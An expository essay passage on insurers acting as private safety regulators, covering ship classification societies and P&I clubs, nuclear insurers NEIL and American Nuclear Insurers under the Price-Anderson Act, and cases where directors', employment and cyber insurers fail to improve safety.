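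The societies also check safety management, meaning how a company runs its ships. *International Safety Management Code failures*, a column in Baird Maritime, argues that some societies audit systems they helped to set up, using auditors they trained. The column is one critic's opinion and does not show that these audits miss more faults than independent ones would.

The clubs try to limit the conflict by choosing which societies to accept. Gard normally requires a society to belong to the International Association of Classification Societies, and it can obtain a ship's records directly from the society. A member who changes societies must tell Gard about every outstanding repair. Without that rule, an owner could escape an expensive repair by moving the ship to a society that did not know about it.

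It is hard to tell whether these conditions make ships safer. Government inspectors can detain a foreign ship in port if they find serious defects, and researchers use detentions as a rough measure of safety. *On ship Detentions* (2023), which uses European and Asian records from 2010 to 2021, reports that the number of detained ships fell over the decade even though the world's fleet grew. It attributes the fall to shipowners' response to stricter regulation. The clubs' rules may also have helped, but the trend cannot show how much, because most large merchant ships were subject to such rules throughout the period. Detentions also depend on how strict the port inspectors are. The evidence that conditions of cover improve safety is therefore weaker for ships than for mills.

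### Why policyholders own these insurers

Mill owners and shipowners formed mutuals, as nuclear power companies did later. In a mutual, each member helps pay for the others' accidents, so members have a reason to want strict rules for everyone. Members also accept the rules more easily when they help run the company. To change how paper mills were built, the factory mutuals set up a separate mutual with mill owners as directors, partly so that the owners would learn what was wrong with their own buildings.

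Insurers owned by shareholders had less reason to make such an effort. The sociologist Marc Schneiberg told Rhodes that American fire insurers tolerated high losses as long as they could raise premiums to match. Local agents fixed prices together, so insurers did not have to fear that rivals would undercut them. Competition from the factory mutuals helped make this harder after 1904.

A strict condition also requires the policyholder to trust the insurer, which could profit by using a trivial breach as an excuse to refuse a claim. A mutual gains less by cheating its members, because any money it saves belongs to them. The Boston company went to court over a claim only once in fifty years. In four cases it paid owners more after they discovered they had left damaged property off their claims.

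### What an owner loses without insurance

A threat to withdraw cover works only if the owner needs the cover. American businesses in the nineteenth century increasingly borrowed to pay for buildings and stock, and Rhodes notes that lenders required fire insurance. A mill owner with a loan could not realistically go uninsured. But a mill that the mutuals rejected could still buy a policy elsewhere, so the owner risked a higher premium rather than closure.

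Atkinson had much less influence over buildings that his company did not insure. He once warned the mayor of Boston that a building under construction was so badly designed that a fire there could spread and kill people. The city's inspector agreed but could not stop the work, because the plans complied with the law. Other insurers covered the finished building at very high rates, and the landlord found tenants by charging low rents. Seven years later the building burned, the fire spread, and several people died. The high premium had reduced the owner's profit without leading him to rebuild.

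Shipowners have fewer ways to avoid an insurer's safety rules. The clubs share their largest claims under a pooling agreement that sets similar requirements, so an owner cannot easily escape the rule by changing clubs. A ship that loses its class may also lose the certificates it needs to sail. Banks that finance ships usually insist on both class and insurance, and many ports turn away ships without proof of insurance against oil spills. An owner who refuses to make a repair may therefore be unable to use the ship.

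## How nuclear insurers inspect and price power plants

An American nuclear power company is even less able than a shipowner to avoid a strict insurer. Federal rules require it to insure against harm to the public and against the cost of cleaning up its own site, and only one organisation sells each kind of cover. Both organisations send engineers into the plants. Neither has a claims record like the one boiler insurers built, because serious accidents at American reactors have been rare. The largest, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, wrecked a reactor but had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

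### A pool and a mutual

American Nuclear Insurers covers a plant's liability to other people. It is a pool, in which ordinary insurance companies each take a fixed share of the premiums and losses. According to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report to Congress prepared for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), insurers joined forces because the country had few reactors over which to spread the cost and a single accident could cause enormous losses. By pooling their money in 1956, they could offer $60 million of cover, when no other American industry had been able to buy more than $15 million.

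The pool's main policy now pays up to $500 million for injuries and damage outside the plant. According to American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance*, each site has this limit for its lifetime, although the pool can restore it after paying claims and generally has. A separate policy covers radiation claims by contractors' workers, with one $500 million limit shared by the whole industry.

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual insurer owned by power companies. It covers damage to the plants, the cost of decontaminating them, and long outages. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each reactor site, so that the owner can afford to make a damaged reactor safe. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* names NEIL as the only insurer that provides this insurance.

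Three Mile Island cost about $973 million to clean up, while the public's claims cost the liability insurers about $71 million, including legal expenses. When a reactor core melts but little radiation escapes, most of the damage is to the owner's property. NEIL, which insures that property, therefore has a stronger financial reason than the liability pool to prevent such accidents.

The two insurers also carry part of each other's risk. In 2019 the pool passed 27.1% of its liability cover to NEIL, or up to $122 million a site at the $450 million limit then in force. The pool in turn reinsures some of NEIL's property cover.

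### Who pays for a large accident

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Power companies feared that one accident could ruin them, and Congress wanted to make sure victims would be paid. The Act capped total liability for an accident at $560 million. Private insurance supplied $60 million, and the federal government promised the other $500 million.

In 1975 Congress began to replace federal indemnity with retrospective premiums, which each power company would pay if an accident anywhere in the industry used up the private insurance. The amount these premiums could raise grew as more reactors opened. When the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor in November 1982, private insurance and retrospective premiums together passed $560 million, and federal indemnity effectively ended for large reactors. It still covers reactors below 100 megawatts.

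The retrospective premium was about $5 million per reactor in 1982 and is now more than thirty times as high. The table shows the amounts in force in July 2025, when 95 reactors were taking part.

| Source of money | Limit | Total available |
|---|---|---|
| The pool's policy for the site | $500 million | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums from all reactor owners | About $158 million per reactor | About $15 billion |
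| Surcharge on the same owners if that may not be enough | About $7.9 million per reactor | About $750 million |
| Further relief, if Congress approves it | No fixed amount | Unknown |

The private insurance and the owners' payments total just over $16 billion. The NRC raised the required private insurance from $450 million to $500 million in January 2024, as the American Nuclear Society notes. Congress has extended the Act to the end of 2065.

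If an accident does $2.5 billion of harm to the public, the pool pays $500 million and the owners of the 95 reactors share the other $2 billion, at about $21 million per reactor. A company with 20 reactors pays about $421 million, even if the accident happened at another company's plant. The Act also limits how much owners must pay each year. In 2020 the limit was $20.5 million per reactor for each accident, so owners would have taken almost seven years to pay the maximum they could owe for one accident.

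The operator's policy also covers any other company that helped cause the accident, such as the maker of a faulty valve. After a severe accident, the insurers give up most of their usual legal defences, and victims have to show only that radioactive material from the plant caused their injury. These rules make compensation faster and simpler, but they also spare a careless supplier from paying the victims itself.

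### What the pool's engineers examine

The pool's engineers inspect plants during design, construction and operation. Their tasks include gathering information for pricing, recommending ways to make losses rarer and smaller, and helping to investigate claims (American Nuclear Insurers, *Engineering for Safety*). Seth Breitmaier, one of the pool's engineering directors, says in *Evaluating risk for advanced nuclear* (2026), a podcast from the insurance broker WTW, that the engineers assess how a plant protects both the public and its workers. For the public, they look at how the plant monitors its radioactive releases and groundwater, prevents fires, stores and ships waste, and prepares for emergencies. For workers, they look at how it measures radiation doses, controls contamination and trains its staff.

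The review begins before the pool issues a policy. If an earlier business contaminated the site, the engineers need enough data to distinguish that contamination from any the new plant might add, because the pool will not pay for the earlier contamination. This can take months. The pool often insures a plant before its safety programmes are complete, usually for only $1 million during construction. The engineers follow the programmes as they develop over several years.

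Breitmaier says the inspections are meant to make claims less likely and to make sure the pool can defend itself against them. Work towards the second goal doesn't always make a plant safer. For example, the pool can use good records of radiation doses to defeat a claim from a worker whose cancer had another cause, but keeping those records does not by itself lower anyone's dose.

The pool's claims history helps explain why its engineers pay so much attention to groundwater, shipping and workers' doses as well as to the risk of a meltdown. From 1957 to 2018 the pool received claims over 243 alleged incidents and paid about $522 million in losses and expenses. Three Mile Island accounted for less than a seventh of that amount.

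The pool's team is small and relies partly on other inspectors. When a new plant prepares to open, the pool's engineers follow the NRC's review. They also use the work of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry set up after Three Mile Island to inspect its own plants. The pool inspects independently of both but keeps in touch with them to avoid repeating their work. This saves money, but some of what the pool knows about a plant is already known to the NRC or INPO.

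### What happens to a plant that ignores NEIL

The operator of the South Texas Project, a two-reactor plant, sends its insurance policies to the NRC as proof of cover. *Nuclear Insurance Protection* (Wilson, 2002) includes the NEIL policy that began in 2001, and *Errata- Nuclear Insurance Protection* (Clark, 2015) includes the one that began in 2014.

Both policies let NEIL inspect the plant at any reasonable time, but neither requires it to or sets a number of visits. Under both, NEIL's reports do not guarantee that the plant is safe. This makes it harder for an owner to sue NEIL over a hazard its inspectors missed.

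By 2014, some of NEIL's loss control standards were compulsory. If an owner broke one of these, NEIL could send a letter naming the breach and the penalty, normally a higher premium, a higher deductible or both. The penalty took effect 31 days later. In the meantime, the owner could correct the fault, ask for an exemption, or give up cover for the equipment concerned.

If NEIL refused an owner's request for an exemption, the penalty applied from the day it would have started without the request. An owner whose turbine failed while NEIL was considering the request could therefore face the higher deductible.

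NEIL could also suspend cover for the equipment, or for any damage that the owner would have avoided by following the rule. It could do so immediately if the owner refused to shut down or repair something dangerous, much as American boiler insurers could in the 1940s. The owner kept its cover for damage it could prove was unrelated to the breach. The ship insurer Gard is harsher, since it can refuse even claims unrelated to the broken rule.

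Under the 2001 policy, NEIL could ask the owner to take a dangerous machine out of service, or to correct poor maintenance or underqualified staffing, and could suspend cover for any resulting accident if the owner refused. The inspection clause did not yet provide for higher premiums or deductibles. Adding them later probably made NEIL's threats more believable. An insurer can easily raise a deductible, but it will hesitate to suspend cover over a minor fault, especially when doing so might put one of its own members in breach of the NRC's insurance rule.

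Under both policies, NEIL may suspend cover if the NRC revokes a reactor's licence or orders it to shut down. The owner must still pay its share of other members' losses during a suspension.

An owner that disagrees with NEIL can ask for a hearing before five employees of other member companies, who give a non-binding opinion. If that does not settle the matter, it goes to arbitration. The five employees understand nuclear plants, and their employers will share the cost if NEIL insures a dangerous one. But their employers' plants may have to meet the same standard, so they also have a reason to be lenient.

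How much these formal powers change what owners do depends on how often NEIL uses them. Even so, reactor owners have much more to fear from NEIL than mill owners had from the factory mutuals, because a reactor owner that lost its property cover would have no other insurer to turn to.

### The engineering rating factor

The liability pool sets each plant's premium mainly by judgement because it has had too few losses to calculate a rate. Its underwriters consider the reactor's type, use and size, the strength of its containment building, and the number of people and value of property nearby. They also compare the plant's operating record with that of every other reactor they insure. A plant with fewer radioactive releases, fewer abnormal events and a better record with the regulator can pay less.

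The inspectors' findings affect the premium through the site's engineering rating factor. For example, according to Breitmaier, if an owner does not deal properly with natural hazards at a site, the pool can change the factor, and therefore the premium, or even decline to insure the plant. Because engineering rating sets premiums by what engineers find at the site and not by past losses, it lets an insurer reward a precaution against an accident that has never happened.

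Nuclear insurers did at one time plan to give losses more influence. *Nuclear Property Insurance*, which describes a rating guide from around 1972, gives the formula for the weight of past losses as

*Z* = *P* / (*P* + *K*)

where *P* is the premium earned over 20 years and *K* is $500 million. The committee behind the guide expected the insurers to have earned about $500 million by 1982, at which point losses would have counted for half. With only $100 million of premiums, they would have counted for a sixth. The committee chose such a high value for *K* because it wanted insurers to build up a large amount of premium before they relied on losses for even half of the rate.

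Engineering rating should encourage safety better than experience rating does in an industry with so few claims. But size and location affect the pool's premiums most, and an owner can do little about either once the plant is open. These charges may affect where a company builds and how large a reactor it chooses. Very expensive property nearby can also raise the premium, which matters now that developers want to put data centres beside reactors.

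The sums at stake are also modest. The average premium for a site was about $1.5 million in 2025, so a 20% increase after a bad inspection would cost the owner about $300,000 more a year.

The owner would probably get much of the $300,000 surcharge back. The pool sets aside about three-quarters of each premium for claims, keeps it for ten years, and then returns part of what is left. In 2018 it returned about 92% of the money it had set aside in 2008, or 70% of the original premiums. At that rate, and if refunds are proportional to premiums, the owner would recover $210,000 after ten years. If it could earn 10% a year on its money, that refund would be worth about $81,000 today, so the surcharge would cost it about $219,000 after the refund.

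The refund depends on the whole industry's claims, not the individual plant's. Even owners who had caused no claims got back only 21.5% of the money set aside in 1989. The plan therefore gives every owner a small stake in its competitors' safety. But it gives owners little extra reason to prevent accidents at their own plants, because the resulting reduction in refunds is shared by all owners.

The pool does not adjust every price for safety. In 2019 it charged a flat $67,000 per power reactor for the policy that covers contractors' workers, because it had found no clear way to tell one plant's risk from another's. Its engineers inspect how a plant protects those workers, but their findings do not affect the price of that policy.

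Premiums also rose only modestly after Three Mile Island, the worst accident the pool had to pay for, according to Arceneaux and colleagues. Their chapter on insurance draws heavily on the pool's own account. The modest increase kept cover affordable, but it also means that other plants improved in the years that followed for reasons other than price.

### The link with the industry's own inspectors

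INPO inspects plants and grades them in categories, with five the worst. It is a private body and cannot revoke a licence or impose a legal fine, but NEIL's policies add a financial penalty for plants graded category five.

Under both South Texas policies, an owner whose plant falls into category five must tell NEIL within seven days and pay an extra premium. NEIL makes this notice a condition of its duty to pay, so an owner that hides the grade also risks losing its cover. Neither policy gives the amount of the extra premium.

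The clause applies only to category five. It gives a very bad plant a reason to improve, but a plant in category three gains nothing under it by reaching category one. NEIL may consider the other grades when it sets the basic premium, but the contract does not promise a discount for them.

Losing INPO membership has more serious consequences. If INPO suspends or cancels an owner's membership, the 2014 policy gives the owner five business days to tell NEIL. If the owner doesn't report it in time and NEIL doesn't learn of it from anyone else, the policy ends automatically. An owner that reports in time keeps its policy, but NEIL's board can cancel any policy with 60 days' notice.

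An owner therefore does not strictly have to belong to INPO to get cover, but one that fell out with INPO would soon have to explain why to NEIL, the only company that sells the property insurance it needs. This may be one reason plants take INPO seriously. It also makes the effects of the two organisations hard to separate, because INPO's inspectors find the faults and NEIL's contract makes it more expensive to leave them uncorrected.

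### What South Texas could owe for other plants' accidents

Members of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) also promise to pay more if losses exceed its reserves. Like the old factory mutuals, NEIL states the maximum as a multiple of the premium. The table shows how this obligation grew at South Texas. The 2006 figures come from the plant's NEIL policy for that year.

| Policy begins | Premium | Multiple | Largest possible call | Policy limit |
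|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2001 | $1,323,600 | 5 | $6,618,000 | $500 million |
| October 2006 | $1,963,000 | 10 | $19,630,000 | $500 million |
| April 2013 | $3,254,500 | 10 | $32,545,000 | $500 million |
| April 2014 | $4,785,000 | 10 | $47,850,000 | $1.5 billion |

The largest possible call rose more than sevenfold between 2001 and 2014, because the multiple doubled and the premium more than tripled. The higher premium does not mean that the plant had become more dangerous, because the policy also covered more. Compared with the 2013 policy from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the 2014 policy had a 47% higher premium but triple the limit. It also included floods and earthquakes, which the 2001 policy covered only if the owner arranged this separately.

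NEIL can call on its members for more money after an accident at any member's plant, and it divides the bill in proportion to their premiums. Suppose premiums totaled $200 million in 2014 and NEIL needed another $500 million after a disaster in a different state. Each member would owe two and a half times its premium, and South Texas would have to pay almost $12 million within 20 business days.

Penalties for breaking NEIL's safety standards count as part of the premium in this calculation. An owner that ignores the inspectors can therefore pay more for its own cover and a larger share of other members' losses, up to the maximum in its policy.

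Because a member may be unable to pay what it has promised after a disaster, NEIL's board can require proof in advance that it could pay, such as a bank's letter of credit or a cash deposit. A member that fails to pay a call, and still has not paid within 15 days of a formal notice, loses its policy but still owes the money.

NEIL had never made such a call by 2019, according to Captive International (2019). InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited* reports that NEIL aims to hold enough money for two accidents that each reach the policy limit. In practice, an accident at one plant would affect other members sooner through the distributions NEIL pays its policyholders, which it can stop when losses are high.

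South Texas could owe about $332 million under the Price-Anderson Act for harm to the public from one accident at another company's plant. This figure uses the 2025 amounts for its two reactors and is almost seven times the largest call under its 2014 property policy.

### Whether cheap insurance goes with safe plants

If the insurers judge plants well, safer plants should pay lower premiums. In *Insurance and the public–private management of risk at US commercial nuclear power plants* (2023), Gudgel compares liability and property premiums with key measures of nuclear safety and finds that they are related. Gudgel's dissertation, *Insurance as a Private Sector Regulator and Promoter of Security and Safety* (2022), studied nuclear power, pollution and the security of hospitals' computer systems, and concluded that insurance can improve safety at firms that work with new technologies.

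A relationship between premiums and safety gives some support to the idea that insurers act as regulators, because an insurer that cannot tell a good plant from a bad one is unlikely to improve either. But the relationship would exist even if no insurer had ever persuaded an owner to change anything. A well-run plant has fewer faults for any inspector to find, so it will do well with the regulator, INPO and its insurers.

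The insurers also use the other inspectors' results. The pool considers a plant's NRC record when it sets the premium, and NEIL charges more after INPO's worst grade. These practices produce some of the agreement between premiums and official ratings. An insurer that only copied the regulator's opinion would have premiums that tracked safety very well without adding any knowledge about it.

Trends over time are also hard to interpret because, after Three Mile Island, INPO began its inspections, the NRC added requirements, and operators gained experience. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, report that American reactors produced less than half of their potential output in the early 1970s and almost 91% in 2010. They treat this mainly as a measure of efficient operation, but they also note that the country had no major nuclear accident in the decades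 after Three Mile Island. They give INPO much of the credit. Insurers may deserve some too, but every plant had to buy insurance throughout, so there are no uninsured plants to compare with.

A better test would follow plants before and after NEIL raised their premiums or deductibles, and compare them with similar plants it did not penalise. Another test would look at equipment that matters much less to the NRC than to NEIL. A broken turbine, for example, can cost a property insurer a great deal without endangering the public. If turbines became more reliable only at plants where NEIL had found faults, NRC oversight would be a less likely explanation for the improvement.

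Until somebody does such a study, the evidence for the insurers' influence comes mostly from what their contracts allow and what their engineers say they do. Some effect is likely, because NEIL has real penalties, expert inspectors and customers who cannot leave. But the size of the effect can't be estimated from this evidence, and it may be small in an industry with so many other inspectors.

### Capped liability and shared bills

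Critics object that the Price-Anderson Act weakens the incentive to prevent the worst accidents, because it caps what the industry must pay for them. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan caused more than $200 billion in damage. A similar accident in the United States would exhaust the $16 billion available from insurers and reactor owners, and victims would depend on Congress for the rest.

A power company with one reactor and $10 billion in assets would lose everything in a $200 billion accident if it had no insurance and no cap on its liability. Under the Act, it would owe about $166 million for harm to the public, or less than 2% of its assets. It would also lose its reactor, but NEIL would pay for much of that loss.

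The cap causes only part of this gap. The company has only $10 billion to lose, so no law could make it pay the other $190 billion. The Act removes the threat to that $10 billion, which still greatly weakens a wealthy owner's incentive to prevent accidents. A small owner with few assets besides its reactor may have to pay more under the Act than it would without it, because it must buy insurance and contribute to the cost of other companies' accidents.

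The federal backstop matters less than it once did. The federal government no longer promises $500 million for accidents at large reactors, and Congress has committed only to consider what further help is needed. That help would go to the victims and wouldn't change the maximum the owner has to pay, so the liability cap weakens the owner's incentive to prevent accidents more than the backstop does.

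The pool's own incentive is also limited, because it pays $500 million whether an accident does $600 million of damage or $200 billion. It has no financial reason to pay for a precaution that would only reduce the damage from $200 billion to $600 million. Many precautions make both kinds of accident less likely, but some, such as rapid evacuation plans, mainly reduce the harm from accidents that have already gone badly wrong.

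Defenders of the system reply that operators have a reason to keep their rivals safe because they pay for each other's accidents, but this reason is weak for a single company. The owner of one reactor pays about 1% of the retrospective premiums after an accident. If a repair at a rival's plant would save all the owners a combined $10 million on average, it would be worth only about $105,000 to that owner, who also has no right to order the repair.

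The owners have much more to gain by acting together, because they would save the whole $10 million. It therefore makes sense for them to pay for a joint body, such as NEIL or INPO, that inspects every plant and puts pressure on the worst. Sharing accident costs can support strict inspection, as it did in the factory mutuals, but only up to the cap, because the owners save nothing through the Act by reducing the damage from an accident from $200 billion to $100 billion.

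Taylor and Wolak give a stronger reason for the owners to watch each other. Other power stations can replace nuclear ones, so a single disaster could lead the public to demand the closure of every reactor. After Three Mile Island, the head of the power company Detroit Edison told other executives that "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". Several European countries decided to give up nuclear power after Fukushima, although the accident happened on another continent.

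This fear probably did more than retrospective premiums to make the industry create INPO. At the time, an owner could expect to pay only about $5 million per reactor for another company's accident, and the claims from Three Mile Island fell far short of using up the private insurance. But owners stood to lose their whole business, and the liability cap did not protect them from that.

The threat of closure has helped keep owners careful despite the cap, but its effect depends on conditions that can change. Taylor and Wolak note that government control of electricity prices also limited how much an owner could gain by taking risks. They warn that changes in the industry in the twenty years before they wrote had created new conflicts between a plant's safety and its owner's finances.

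## When insurers do not improve their clients' safety

Nuclear insurers can send engineers into a plant whose owner cannot buy cover elsewhere. Most insurers know less about their customers and have much less power over them. Some never visit their customers, and some teach them how to avoid lawsuits without making anyone safer. These cases are the main reason scholars still dispute the regulation thesis, the claim that insurers often reduce harm below what it would be without insurance.

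### What insurers know that agencies may not

Ben-Shahar and Logue compare insurers with the agencies and courts that would otherwise regulate safety. A regulator has to know what firms are doing, how often it causes harm, and how much a precaution would help. In the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes for Regulation*, they point out that agencies often inspect only a small sample of an industry's conduct and courts see only what the two sides choose to present.

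Insurers already collect much of this information when they question firms before selling them a policy and when they investigate claims. Logue (2015), in *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate*, argues that it would be wasteful for a government to gather the same facts again. Logue also thinks insurers have better motives than government agencies, which sometimes come to serve the firms they regulate, especially when those firms are few and rich and the people at risk are scattered among the public. An insurer that misses a cheap way to prevent accidents pays more claims and may lose customers to a rival that finds it.

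Suppose a badly designed lawnmower injures its owner. If the law doesn't hold the manufacturer liable, the owner's health insurer pays, but health insurers neither ask which lawnmowers their customers use nor charge more for dangerous ones. The manufacturer's liability insurer does ask about the design, the quality checks and the number sold. Ben-Shahar and Logue see this as a reason to make manufacturers liable whether or not they were careless, since the cost then falls on the insurer best placed to reduce it.

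*Outsourcing Regulation* concedes that an insurer's interests sometimes differ from society's, and it does not claim that insurers always do better than governments. Logue adds that an insurer cannot force anyone to do anything, and that many insurers barely adjust their premiums for safety because the information costs too much. Most policies last only a year, so an insurer has little reason to prevent losses that will happen after the policy ends. The law professor Catherine Sharkey admired *Outsourcing Regulation* in a review for the online journal Jotwell, but noted that some of its claims still needed empirical testing.

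### The objection that insurers mostly repair their own damage

Abraham and Schwarcz accept that insurers inspect, advise and charge for risk, but they object that most of this only limits the extra harm that insurance itself causes.

In the example of the plant that might cause a $10 million accident, a $6 million deductible leads an owner with $20 million to spend $100,000 on precautions. The insurer can truthfully report that this spending cut the risk by two-fifths, but the owner would have spent the same amount without insurance.

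Abraham and Schwarcz regard a deductible as simply the absence of insurance for part of the loss. Trout replies that even a small deductible can change behaviour out of proportion to its size. That may be true, but it answers the objection only if the firm ends up more careful than it would have been without insurance.

The same objection weakens much of the evidence from workers' compensation. After a premium increase, Californian employers reduced their claims more than other insured employers did, but nobody compared them with similar employers who had to pay for injuries themselves.

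### When each side is right

Trout tries to predict which side will be right about a given industry. The answer depends on how far the industry's care would fall short without insurance, and on how much of that shortfall insurers can and will correct.

Firms may take too little care for reasons other than a lack of assets. They may be racing competitors to market, expecting the government to rescue them, underestimating disasters they have never experienced, or counting on others to protect the industry's reputation. Trout expects insurers to have less carelessness to correct when the victims are customers, because customers, unlike a factory's neighbours, can stop buying from a firm that injures them.

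How much an insurer improves its customers' safety depends on the customers, the risk, who owns the insurer, and how many rivals it has. Trout cites studies in which insurance for small, frequent pollution had at best a weak benefit and sometimes made pollution worse, while insurance for oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced harm. This fits the theory that insurers work harder when a single loss is large. But one of the studies of routine pollution comes from China, so differences between countries could also explain the pattern.

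### Safety research that rivals can copy

Suppose an insurer covers ten plants like the one above and spends $5 million developing a valve that cuts each plant's yearly risk of a $10 million accident from 5% to 3%. Its expected claims fall by $2 million a year. When the policies come up for renewal a year later, a rival that spent nothing on the valve can offer the plants a premium based on the lower risk. The insurer has to match that price or lose the customers, so it recovers only $2 million of the $5 million it spent.

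Abraham and Schwarcz consider this a serious obstacle to insurers' safety work. A customer whose risk falls can also buy less insurance, unless the law requires the coverage. And some precautions protect property that a rival insures, as when sprinklers in one building keep a fire from spreading to the next.

Insurers can avoid the problem by paying for research together, as American car insurers do for crash tests. Ben-Shahar and Logue also argue that insurers take account of benefits their customers would ignore. Their example is Lojack, a hidden transmitter that helps recover stolen cars. It discourages thieves in general, so it also protects cars without one. Insurers often take 20% off the premium of an owner who fits it. However, an insurer with a tenth of the local market gains only about a tenth of that wider protection. The rest goes to its rivals' customers, so the insurer still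 has too little reason to pay for it.

A monopoly insurer keeps the whole benefit of preventing losses, and Trout cites research on housing insurance in Switzerland as evidence that monopolies invest more in prevention. Trout also reports that a concentrated market has helped insurers that cover ransom payments to kidnappers. Siegelman and Parchomovsky (2020), in *Moral Hazard Due to Parties Other Than Insureds*, explain that kidnappers who expect an insurer to pay may take more hostages. Deductibles do little about that because kidnappers don't pay them, so these insurers need unusual methods. An insurer that paid too generously could make kidnapping more profitable and endanger every other insurer's customers. This is easier to prevent when there are few insurers. Italy and Colombia banned the insurance instead. Some evidence suggests that kidnappings fall after such bans, but Siegelman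 and Parchomovsky admit it is weak.

### Insurers that stop asking questions

Almost every American public company buys insurance for its directors and senior managers, which pays when shareholders sue them for offences such as misleading investors. An insurer that pays for misconduct should want to prevent it. But Tom Baker and Sean Griffith, who interviewed underwriters, brokers and corporate risk managers for *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (2006), found that insurers neither monitored how companies were run during the policy nor controlled legal costs after a lawsuit began.

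Baker and Griffith partly blame who buys the insurance. Managers choose the policy, though the company pays for it, and they would rather have an insurer that doesn't monitor them closely, even if shareholders might like one that does.

One person the researchers interviewed had run an insurer founded on the idea that companies would welcome help avoiding lawsuits. The business failed, and its former head explained why in The D&O Diary's *Why Aren't D&O Insurers Better Corporate Governance Monitors?* (2006). Few companies would spend time on even a free service if just one other insurer offered similar cover at a similar price without it. Some of the companies' lawyers saw the insurer's advisers as competition, or suspected that the insurer was looking for reasons to refuse claims. Good advisers were expensive, and the insurer could not offer a large enough discount to make their advice worth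 following.

Ben-Shahar and Logue expect competition to reward insurers that find useful precautions. That works when a customer can see that a precaution saves more than it costs. A mill owner who bought sprinklers kept a much cheaper policy and could see that the sprinklers put out fires. But a company that improves its governance gets little or no discount, and shareholders may still sue it when its whole industry runs into trouble.

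Competition also makes insurers less demanding at certain times. In a "soft market", insurers cut prices to win business and have less money and less reason to insist on precautions. When cover is scarce and expensive, they can be stricter. Trout adds that underwriters may be tempted to sell cheap cover for harms that take decades to appear, such as asbestos diseases, because their successors will deal with the claims.

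### Insurers that get their money back later

Verstein (2022), in *Changing Guards*, blames too little competition for the same failure. Between 2012 and 2018, about 93% to 96% of companies that bought directors' insurance kept the same insurer from one year to the next. At a retention rate of 95%, the average client would stay with its insurer for about 20 years.

An insurer that keeps a client for many years can recover its losses by raising premiums, without preventing any losses. Suppose a lawsuit costs the insurer $10 million. If it can raise the company's premium by $1 million a year for the next ten years, it gets its money back, apart from interest. The policy then works like a loan, and the insurer has little reason to check the managers beforehand. Verstein calls this passive insurance. An active insurer would investigate the company, charge for the risk it found, and discourage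 dangerous behaviour.

Passive insurance fails if customers leave after a claim, so Verstein would bar insurers from covering the same company for more than five years. American law already requires audit partners to rotate off a client after five years, in the hope that they will be more honest about a client they will lose anyway.

The two explanations are less contradictory than they seem. Managers rarely change insurers, but the possibility that they would may be enough to deter an insurer from asking awkward questions. Rotation would stop insurers from relying on later premiums, but managers would still choose the next insurer. It could also make other industries less safe. The sprinklers in New England's mills would have taken about 15 years to pay for themselves through lower fire losses, so an insurer that had to leave after five would have had much less reason to promote them.

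The D&O Diary doubts that directors' insurance encourages misconduct, arguing that managers worry more about prosecutors, regulators and public disgrace, which insurance cannot remove. Its writer was by then a broker of this insurance, with an interest in defending it, but the argument is reasonable. If it is correct, insurers have failed to improve how companies behave but have not made it much worse.

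### Avoiding the lawsuit and not the harm

A liability insurer pays only when its customer is held responsible. It can therefore save money by preventing harm or by making harm harder to prove, and it has no financial reason to prefer prevention when prevention costs more.

An employer, for instance, can reduce its risk of losing a discrimination case by treating its staff fairly, or by keeping better paperwork and running training courses that will impress a judge. Trout cites a 2015 study of the insurance that covers such cases, in which Shauhin Talesh found that insurers mostly coached employers on how to avoid being sued.

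Insurance against computer attacks creates a similar conflict. After hackers steal a company's customer records, a frank report on what went wrong would help the company fix its systems, but it could also help the customers sue. Trout reports that Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers hire lawyers who hide damaging information, which reduces the company's liability but raises the risk of further harm.

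Cyber insurers, often together with security companies, offer customers tools and advice for preventing attacks. Drawing on interviews, observation and documents, Talesh concludes in *Insuring Cyberinsecurity* (2025) that these services reassure customers and the public but do not improve security enough, and that government agencies defer to the insurers' practices without evidence that they work. The large number of successful attacks does not by itself prove that the services do too little for security, since there might have been even more attacks without the insurers. Comparing similar insured and uninsured companies would be a better test.

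Insurers can help more when a precaution is easy to check. In 2021 the US government's cybersecurity agency reported that victims of recent attacks on cloud services had often neglected basic protections such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. Some insurers now refuse to cover companies that don't use it. This is an improvement, but attackers change their methods, and insurers find it much harder to judge a company's defences as a whole.

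Trout proposes clearer and stricter liability. If a company must pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was, the insurer gains nothing by making it look careful. Strict liability does not remove the problem completely, though. Workers' compensation already pays regardless of fault, and some employers still reduce their costs by suppressing workers' claims.

### Insurers sued for careless inspections

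In most American states, an insurer that inspects a factory takes on a duty to do so with reasonable care, which it would not have if it never visited. If it carelessly misses a fault, the victims of a resulting accident may be able to sue it. Courts apply the same principle to rescues. A passer-by can generally ignore a drowning stranger, but someone who begins a rescue must carry it out with reasonable care.

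Inspecting a client can expose an insurer to claims much larger than the policy. Suppose an insurer has sold $8 million of cover to a plant that explodes and does $100 million of harm. The insurer owes at most $8 million if it never inspected the plant, but if its engineer carelessly overlooked the cause, victims might try to recover the other $92 million from the insurer.

Officials at several large insurers told Logue that they avoid getting too involved in customers' safety decisions for this reason. Logue could not verify their claim, because insurers rarely share the necessary data. The fear does not keep insurers out of safety in every industry, since they still inspect boilers, factories and reactors. They also try to protect themselves through their contracts, as the nuclear insurer NEIL does.

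Some states protect workers' compensation insurers from these lawsuits. This protection should lead to more inspections, but perhaps worse ones, because insurers would no longer have to pay for their engineers' mistakes. The threat of being sued can also give an insurer that inspects a reason to care about harm above the policy limit, which would otherwise cost it nothing.

### BP and the losses it kept

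Large companies commonly pay for small losses themselves and insure against large ones. In the early 1990s the oil company BP decided instead that it would generally insure losses below about $10 million and bear most larger ones itself. Neil Doherty and Clifford Smith describe the decision in *Corporate Insurance Strategy* (1993).

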